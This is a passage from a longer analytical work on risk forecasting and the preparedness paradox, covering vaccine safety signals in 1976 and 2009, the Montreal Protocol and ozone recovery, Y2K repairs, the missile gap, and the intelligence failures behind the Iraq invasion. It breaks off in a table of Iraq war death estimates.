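In August 1976 a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans intended to get the vaccine. That share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths, and demand varied widely from place to place. By December 16, Houston had vaccinated only 10% of its adults and San Antonio nearly a third.

It is much less clear whether the program reduced vaccination in later years. Maro, Fryback and colleagues (2014), in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, wrote that the program had lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. Their computer model included possible falls of 10% and 25% in future demand, but they based these figures on anecdotes about 1976 and small studies, and said that no empirical research had validated them. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the publicity might even have helped by making millions of people aware that flu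 vaccines existed.

Records from the next two winters suggest weak demand. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013), the government bought 3.4 million doses for 1978–79, but clinics gave only about one million. The following year they gave more than 1.4 million of 2.4 million doses. There is no comparable program from before 1976, so these figures can't show that distrust was the reason. This evidence is far weaker than the comparison of siblings in India after the Emergency. The CDC probably lost standing with journalists and politicians, but a lasting fall in vaccination remains unproven.

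### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 another flu virus that had come from pigs spread around the world. This time health services vaccinated people against a pandemic that was already under way.

European countries mainly used Pandemrix, a vaccine containing an ingredient meant to strengthen the immune response, and gave over 31 million doses. By August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland had reported a possible link to narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* (Cauchi, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish study in which vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 developed narcolepsy at 12.7 times the rate of unvaccinated people, with a plausible range of 6 to 31 times. Across several countries, the rate was 5 to 14 times as high in vaccinated children and adolescents, and 3 to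 8 times as high in adults during the first year. These relative rates cannot be compared directly with the 1976 figure of one extra case per 100,000, which is an absolute rate.

Studies in the United States and South Korea, which used other vaccines, found no such increase. Catching flu may also have raised the risk of narcolepsy, although some researchers concluded that infection was not the main cause. Several countries now compensate people who developed the disorder after receiving Pandemrix.

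The experience of 1976 led researchers to watch closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* covered 303 patients in seven European countries. It compared how often the syndrome began in the 42 days after vaccination with how often it began at other times in the same people. The rate after vaccination was 3.5 times as high before adjustment, and 1.9 times as high after adjusting for the time of year and for doctors' reluctance to vaccinate people who had already had the syndrome. Cauchi and colleagues put the usual excess from flu vaccines at one to three cases per million, at most about a third of the 1976 rate.

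Health officials had also learned to prepare for coincidences. *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (Deeks, Lim and colleagues, 2011) calculated how many vaccinated people would develop the syndrome by chance, so that officials could recognize a real excess. CDC had no comparable public estimate when the three people died in Pittsburgh.

By then, American planners had also accepted that a government could make a vaccine without immediately giving it to people. Iskander and colleagues describe how the government began stockpiling vaccine against H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Alexander had recommended much the same approach for swine flu in 1976.

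## The ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug

Damage to the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug are harder to judge than swine flu, because people worked for years to prevent both disasters and neither happened. Either could be an example of the preparedness paradox. Measurements and well-tested chemistry show that the danger to the ozone layer was real and that a treaty reduced it, but people still disagree about how much of the repair work for the computer bug was necessary.

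### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators, and later spray cans, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and they were safe to breathe because they hardly reacted with anything.

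In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms loose. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which could have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine to start again. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them, which was a strong argument against waiting for proof.

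The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised that figure to about 16% in 1979, then cut it to between 2% and 4% in 1984 as measurements of the chemical reactions improved.

The first bans covered only spray cans, where CFCs were easiest to replace. In 1978 the United States prohibited CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of its CFC use, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. Manufacturers switched to propellants such as butane, which were cheaper but flammable. World production of the main CFCs fell for several years but was back near its 1974 peak by the mid-1980s, because industry was using more of them in refrigeration and foam.

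### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Forecasters had expected a small, gradual loss, mostly at much higher altitudes.

They had left out the clouds that form over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, these clouds form in very cold air trapped by a ring of wind called the polar vortex. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring.

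Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, on September 16, 1987. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole that month to find its cause, and the conclusive results came out later. The negotiators therefore acted on a theory that had good laboratory support, without proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

The Montreal Protocol was still a very good bet. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares the ozone and climate treaties, cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. On those figures, the treaty was worth its cost if there was even a 0.6% chance that the theory of ozone depletion was right. Most of the benefits were skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the total depends heavily on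 how the agency valued future lives.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty began with a fairly mild cut. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998. Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under those terms. But countries unwilling to promise a complete ban in 1987 could accept a partial one, which gave companies a reason to develop substitutes.

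The treaty also required its members to reconsider the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The American vaccination program of 1976 had lacked review points of this kind. The first reports supported much tighter limits. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

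Governments could act quickly because a tighter schedule for chemicals that the treaty already covers is only an adjustment, which takes effect automatically. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from adding a new group of chemicals, which requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year received a grace period, during which they could increase their use before cutting it. Since 1990 a fund paid for mainly by richer countries has covered the extra cost of switching. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's technology panel had estimated that the fund needed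 between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, but the United States and other donors objected that the estimate assumed the largest possible program and that past overestimates had left money unspent.

The treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that refused to join would therefore have struggled to buy CFCs and could not have built a business exporting them to members. All 198 eligible parties eventually joined. The treaty also allows members to punish one another, though they rarely do. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of controlled gases, the first time they had done this.

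Exemptions limited the harm from the ban where substitutes were poor. Asthma inhalers could use CFCs for years after the general ban, and airliners still carry halon 1301, a fire-suppressing gas that destroys ozone. The exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, has allowed more emissions than governments expected. They assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstocks would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6% and reports that production has risen.

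Scientists can check countries' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, are still higher than countries' reports imply. In November 2026 governments asked for more analysis of this discrepancy but failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

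### What would have happened without the treaty

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the protocol in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009). They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year, and used a model in which ozone, temperature and winds affect one another. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

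The simulation's least realistic assumption is that nobody would have reacted. If the ozone layer had visibly thinned over large cities, governments would almost certainly have restricted CFCs eventually, even without the treaty. The simulation therefore shows how dangerous the chemicals were but overstates the treaty's effect by 2065. Even so, a delay of ten or twenty years would have done lasting damage, because the gases stay in the air for so long.

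A study of a shorter period is less prone to this problem. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. The EPA has estimated, also in comparison with no controls at all, that the protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

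The measurements fit this account. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

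The size of the hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty because the weather affects it so much. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman said that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

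The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may change with the 2026 assessment. Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Reimann and colleagues calculated that leaks of chemical feedstocks could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists spacecraft debris as another possible cause of delay and puts full recovery closer to the 2070s.

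### The side effects of replacing CFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone in the same way. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and by 2016 global use of them was growing 10% to 15% a year. That October, governments meeting in Rwanda added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. Richer countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045.

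Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tons of carbon dioxide, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Secretariat projects that the limits will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. By October 2026, 175 countries and other parties had ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year.

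The treaty still helped the climate, though HFCs reduced the benefit. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and usually stronger ones. Over a century, a ton of CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, warms the climate about seven times as much as a ton of HFC-134a, which replaced it in cars. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Critics of HFCs can fairly say that better substitutes were possible for some uses, and that governments took almost thirty years to require them.

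Asthma patients suffered a smaller harm, but they had little choice about it. At the end of 2008, the United States banned inhalers that used CFCs to deliver albuterol, the most common asthma medicine. Cheap generic inhalers disappeared, and patients had to buy patented, branded ones that used HFC propellants. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that privately insured Americans paid an average of $13.60 per prescription in 2004, $25 just after the ban and $21 by the end of 2010. Patients used slightly less albuterol as it became more expensive, but the researchers found no significant increase in hospital stays or emergency visits.

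That result is weak evidence about people without insurance, who had to pay the full price. This last step also had a tiny benefit for the ozone layer, since inhalers had used only about 1% of the world's CFCs at their peak. Regulators made a bad decision under a good treaty, because they could have waited for generic inhalers with the new propellant and the delay would have hardly affected the ozone layer. Patients now face another change of propellant because of the limits on HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat lists inhalers among the uses that are hard to convert, because replacements must meet strict safety standards.

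A newer family of refrigerants, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), breaks down within days or weeks and warms the climate very little. Some HFOs turn into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into rivers and groundwater, where it persists almost indefinitely. Under some definitions, the acid and many HFOs count as PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that European regulators have proposed to restrict. Researchers have not shown that the acid harms people at present levels, but it would be very difficult to remove from the environment if it proved harmful. In July 2026 a member of the treaty's technology panel told delegates that decisions on PFAS, and delays in making them, could affect which alternatives are available, according to an Ozone Secretariat record of the meeting.

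| Effect of the treaty | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Ozone loss avoided, if nobody had ever limited the chemicals | 67% of the world's ozone by 2065 |
| Warming averted by the original limits | Up to 1°C by 2050 |
| Warming from HFCs that the Kigali Amendment is meant to avoid | Up to 0.5°C by 2100 |
| Extra payment for an albuterol inhaler, insured US patients | About $11 per prescription at first |
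| Health damage from trifluoroacetic acid | None shown at present levels |

Each of these harms is far smaller than the benefit. Governments used the same treaty to limit the largest one, because the treaty's panels were already tracking the replacement gases and its members knew how to phase out a chemical.

### Two-digit dates

The year 2000 bug, often called Y2K, arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save memory when it was expensive, so 1965 became 65. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and correctly get 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Programs could also reject a credit card that expired in "00", or sort new records as if they were a century old. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, which most years ending in 00 are not.

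Such errors were easy to understand but hard to find, because dates appeared throughout old, undocumented programs. The most reliable repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, called windowing, made programs read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, and in January 2020 New Scientist reported that some programs repaired this way had begun to fail.

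The danger was visible before 2000. In the early 1990s a school system in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join a kindergarten class because its records gave her birth year as "88". When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants as a test, the security system locked and nobody could get out. Such tests are direct evidence that some unrepaired systems would have failed, but not of how many failures would have been serious or how quickly staff could have dealt with them.

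### What the repairs cost and what still failed

The consulting firm Gartner forecast that fixing the year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, a range that was widely quoted. In late 1999 the US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion, including roughly $8 billion for the federal government. These estimates are rough, partly because many organizations replaced computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

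The hundred billion dollars spent on repairs was about 1% of American output in 1999. If repairs could entirely prevent a recession costing 3% of a year's output, about as deep as the one in 1973–75, they were worth the money as long as the chance of that recession without them was above one in three. Edward Yardeni, a prominent economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of such a recession at 70% even with repairs under way, but few other economists were so pessimistic.

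There were failures, though most were minor:

- In the last days of 1999, thousands of British shops could not process cards, because their machines checked dates a few days ahead.
- Just after midnight on January 1, equipment that monitored radiation failed at a Japanese nuclear plant, with no effect on safety.
- A video rental shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for returning a film a hundred years late.
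- The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours, and officials later said that a faulty repair had been responsible.
- A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. Four affected pregnancies went undetected.

The satellite failure is a small example of harm caused by a remedy. The Sheffield failure was the most serious, and it continued for months because the computer produced believable wrong answers instead of crashing. Other errors of that kind may never have been discovered.

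### Quiggin's test

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005) he proposed comparing countries and organizations that did little repair work with those that did a lot. If repairs had prevented a disaster, the first group should have suffered many more failures, but it did not. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia and had no more trouble.

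The same was true within the United States. In September 1999 only 28% of American school systems had finished repairing their most important computers, yet schools opened normally in January. By one estimate, 1.5 million small businesses had made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the federal Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, close to its daily average.

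Quiggin thought that most organizations should have repaired their critical systems and fixed the rest only if they failed. He attributed the excessive work to officials' incentives. A manager would be blamed for skipping the checks if a system then failed, but not for checking too much.

### The replies to the test

Those who had led the repairs answered that late starters benefited from other people's work. Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers corrected their products for every customer, so an Italian firm could install a repair that American customers had demanded. Multinational companies fixed their foreign branches and pressured their suppliers. By 1999 engineers had also learned that chips embedded in machinery, once a major fear, seldom used the year, so late starters could skip those checks. In an experiment, this would mean that the comparison group had received part of the treatment,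 which the researchers in Matlab grouped their villages to prevent.

The other reply was that countries depended on computers to different degrees. A Russian power station with manual controls could not fail because of a date. Small businesses mostly used recent personal computers with standard software, while the worst problems were in the decades-old programs of banks, insurers and government agencies. This reply is convincing for Russia and small businesses, but much less so for Italy and South Korea, which were industrial countries with modern banks and telephone networks.

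The two sides are partly answering different questions. Quiggin's comparisons are good evidence that much of the later and more routine spending achieved little, since organizations that skipped it did fine. They don't show that banks could safely have left their old programs alone, because hardly any large bank did. Repairing those programs probably prevented serious losses, but checking every office computer and piece of machinery probably didn't. Researchers would need failure records from organizations with similar computers and very different budgets to estimate how much of the total spending prevented serious losses.

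Officials could have learned some of this before January 2000. Canada, Japan and New York State began their 2000 fiscal years on April 1, 1999, and most other American states followed on July 1, so many accounting programs had to handle dates in 2000 months early. Few reported serious trouble. Continuing work on critical systems was still reasonable, because this was weak evidence about systems nobody had repaired and the deadline could not move. But the lack of trouble was a good reason to stop paying for checks on equipment whose failure would only be a nuisance.

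## Forecasts of attack: the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq

Unlike ozone or computer clocks, a hostile government can hide its weapons or exaggerate them, and it may react to an opponent's preparations in ways that make war more likely. The United States has badly overestimated a hostile government's weapons at least twice. Around 1960 it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles, and it built a huge force of its own. In 2003 it invaded Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

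### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Three months later American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Strategists feared that a surprise attack would destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate.

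There was no solid evidence for the figure of 500 missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure to an earlier scare about bombers. In 1955 American observers counted 28 long-range bombers at a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. Forecasts soon reached 500 bombers. CIA economists then noticed that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not the ten that the forecast assumed. After the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but applied its figure of 500 to missiles.

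The table compares their forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some evidence already suggested that the forecast was too high. The Soviets were testing ICBMs much less often than experts had expected. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. Air Force officers replied that American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Some showed slides of medieval monasteries that they said might have missiles inside. They also had a budget to defend, since more Soviet missiles would justify more American ones. Army and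 Navy analysts made lower forecasts, but their colleagues discounted these because both services competed with the Air Force for money. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but forecast ICBM numbers more accurately, so the secrecy of the Soviet program cannot fully explain the American error.

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. A year later, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers (*National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). They concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better one. The Air Force dissented and put the number of launchers at about 50.

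The CIA talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. That is partly fair, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and politicians repeated the highest figures that Air Force officers leaked.

### The American buildup and Cuba

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. Within weeks of his inauguration, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* described the uproar that followed. The buildup continued anyway. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in underground silos, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than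 2,200 warheads, although he said 400 would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

Kennedy had his own doubts. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he told advisers in December 1962, according to a transcript in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*. The historian Timothy Naftali, on the panel in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said the reason was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviets later began a large program and pulled ahead.

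Some of the response was sensible even though the forecast was wrong. Submarines and underground silos were hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they gave both sides less reason to strike first in a crisis. But after September 1961 the US government knew it was well ahead, so continuing to build on that scale was an overcorrection.

Historians disagree about whether the American buildup drove the Soviets to build more missiles. McNamara came to think that each side had been reacting to the other, and conceded that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that supports modernizing American nuclear forces, disputes this "action-reaction" account. The dates support the skeptics for the early years. An estimate published by the Office of the Historian shows that American analysts believed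 urgent work on the second Soviet ICBM had begun in about 1958, and that by October 1963 they knew of 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, all begun before December 1961, when most of Kennedy's missiles did not yet exist. The much larger Soviet expansion of the later 1960s could have been a reaction to those missiles, or it could have been planned regardless.

The link to Cuba is better documented. In October 1961 Kennedy's government said publicly that the United States was ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Naftali cites Soviet records in which Khrushchev responded by deciding to put pressure on the United States around the world, and believes this led to the missile crisis of 1962. He finds it odd that nobody suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedys had a secret channel to him.

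Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviewed five explanations for why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. He thinks the strongest two are that Khrushchev wanted to narrow the American lead and to protect Cuba from invasion. Missiles in Cuba would have at least doubled the number of Soviet warheads that could reach the United States. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which the United States had sent partly because of Sputnik and the supposed missile gap. The American response to a gap that did not exist therefore probably contributed to the crisis, but it would not have been enough without Khrushchev's recklessness. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who call his plan a "remarkably poorly thought-through gamble".

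### The forecast about Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors destroyed a great deal but left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspections. For the next four years, outsiders had little direct evidence of what Iraq was doing.

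In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorize war, American intelligence agencies finished an estimate they had written in about three weeks. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials, and it published its main report in 2004.

| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had them (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tons of agent | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
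| Biological weapons | Iraq had them (high confidence) and could make more in mobile laboratories | No stockpile or mobile laboratories; Iraq gave up the program in the mid-1990s |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had none but would probably build one by 2007–2009 (moderate confidence) | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it decayed |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit (high confidence) | Iraq was developing such missiles |

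Some specialists dissented in 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons program. Energy Department experts, who knew the most about enriching uranium, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably for something else. Air Force analysts doubted that Iraq had designed its small drones for biological attacks.

The agencies had only low confidence in their judgments about whether Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, would attack the United States or give weapons to terrorists, the issue most relevant to war. They thought he was avoiding such attacks for fear of provoking an invasion but might change his mind if he believed one was coming, and by that reasoning an invasion could cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

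### Why the analysts were wrong

Analysts had underestimated Iraq before. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered a nuclear program far more advanced than the CIA had thought. In 1995, after years of denial, Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that this history had made analysts too ready to assume the worst. The analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, as Air Force analysts had done with Soviet missiles.

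In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee described a second error, which it called layering. Analysts built one uncertain judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, they saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots and took them for decontamination vehicles. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, then that it had a large stockpile, and then that it had resumed production. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all four were right would be 41%. The Robb-Silberman commission added that analysts had seen more activity at suspected sites in 2002 partly because American satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often.

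Several important sources were also unreliable. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had been unable to question properly. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The British inquiry under John Chilcot reported in 2016 that one source's account of nerve agent in glass containers resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*.

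Hussein made it easier to conclude wrongly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them, even as he told the UN he did not. Khrushchev had also bluffed out of weakness, but few analysts seriously considered that Hussein might be doing the same.

Neither American inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions, but the Robb-Silberman commission said that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. Politicians then removed much of the doubt that remained. Chilcot found that the British government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

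### An existing policy and a new reason

Some American officials had wanted to overthrow Hussein long before 2002. In 1998 Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, later the two most senior officials at the Pentagon, signed a public letter urging President Clinton to remove him. That year Congress made regime change official policy, though it did not authorize an invasion.

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, made an invasion politically possible. An aide's notes show that Rumsfeld asked that afternoon for information on whether to strike Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq at a meeting four days later. President George W. Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first, but in November he told Rumsfeld to update the plans for war with Iraq. The official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry them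 out.

Bush ordered war planning almost a year before the agencies wrote their estimate, so the estimate cannot have been the origin of the policy. In 2003 Wolfowitz told Vanity Fair that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for war because everyone in the government could agree on it. Most of these officials probably still believed the forecast, and had little reason to check it closely because it supported a policy they already wanted.

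### A small chance treated as a certainty

International lawyers distinguish preemptive war, which forestalls an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, which removes a danger that might develop later. President Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Bush's national security strategy of September 2002 allowed action even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain.

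The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Officials later made the same kind of argument for invading Iraq when they warned that the final proof might be a mushroom cloud.

Cheney's approach replaces p with 1 in the decision rule given earlier. A small probability can justify action against an enormous loss, such as a flu pandemic like that of 1918, but only when the response does little harm. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 500,000 people and a war would be sure to prevent it. Counting only deaths, a war that killed 5,000 people would be expected to save more lives than it took if the probability of attack were above 1%. For a war that killed 300,000, roughly the number that violence in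 Iraq eventually killed, the probability would have to be above 60%.

### The inspections and the case against waiting

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections by mid-March. They found some empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. They found no chemical or biological weapons, even at sites that Western intelligence agencies had suggested. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program and said that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were fake. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said that Iraq was cooperating more and that his remaining work would take months, but the invasion began within two weeks.

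Defenders of the invasion had serious reasons to distrust Hussein. He had invaded Iran and Kuwait, used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers, and killed up to 5,000 people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Inspectors had missed major programs before. Iraq had let them back in only because an army was gathering on its border, and the United States could not keep that army there forever. If the army went home, defenders argued, Hussein would expel the inspectors again, sanctions would weaken, and the next confrontation might be with a nuclear-armed Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group supported part of this argument when it concluded that Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended.

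Many defenders of the invasion also believed that sanctions were killing huge numbers of Iraqi children, so waiting would mean more deaths. The best-known figure, about 500,000 child deaths, came from a 1999 survey. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the data, and later surveys found no such rise in child mortality.

In early 2003, even governments that opposed the war suspected that Iraq had some chemical weapons, and the suspicion was reasonable. But an intention to rebuild weapons after sanctions ended was not an urgent danger while sanctions and inspections were both in place. A few more months of inspections would have done far less harm than a war and could have changed the decision. Given the evidence available at the time, the invasion was an overcorrection. Chilcot similarly concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before peaceful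 options were exhausted.

### Deaths and costs

Researchers have counted the dead in different ways. Iraq Body Count, a British project, adds up deaths in press reports and checks them against hospital and morgue records. It misses deaths that nobody recorded. Other researchers asked a sample of households who had died. The Iraq Family Health Survey (2008) estimated violent deaths, while Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (2006) and Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected at the prewar death rate.

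| Source | Period | Estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003 to the early 2020s | About 187,000–210,000 civilians killed by violence |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, 9,345 households | March 2003–June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths (104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues, 1,849 households | March 2003–July 2006 | 655,000 excess deaths (393,000–943,000) |
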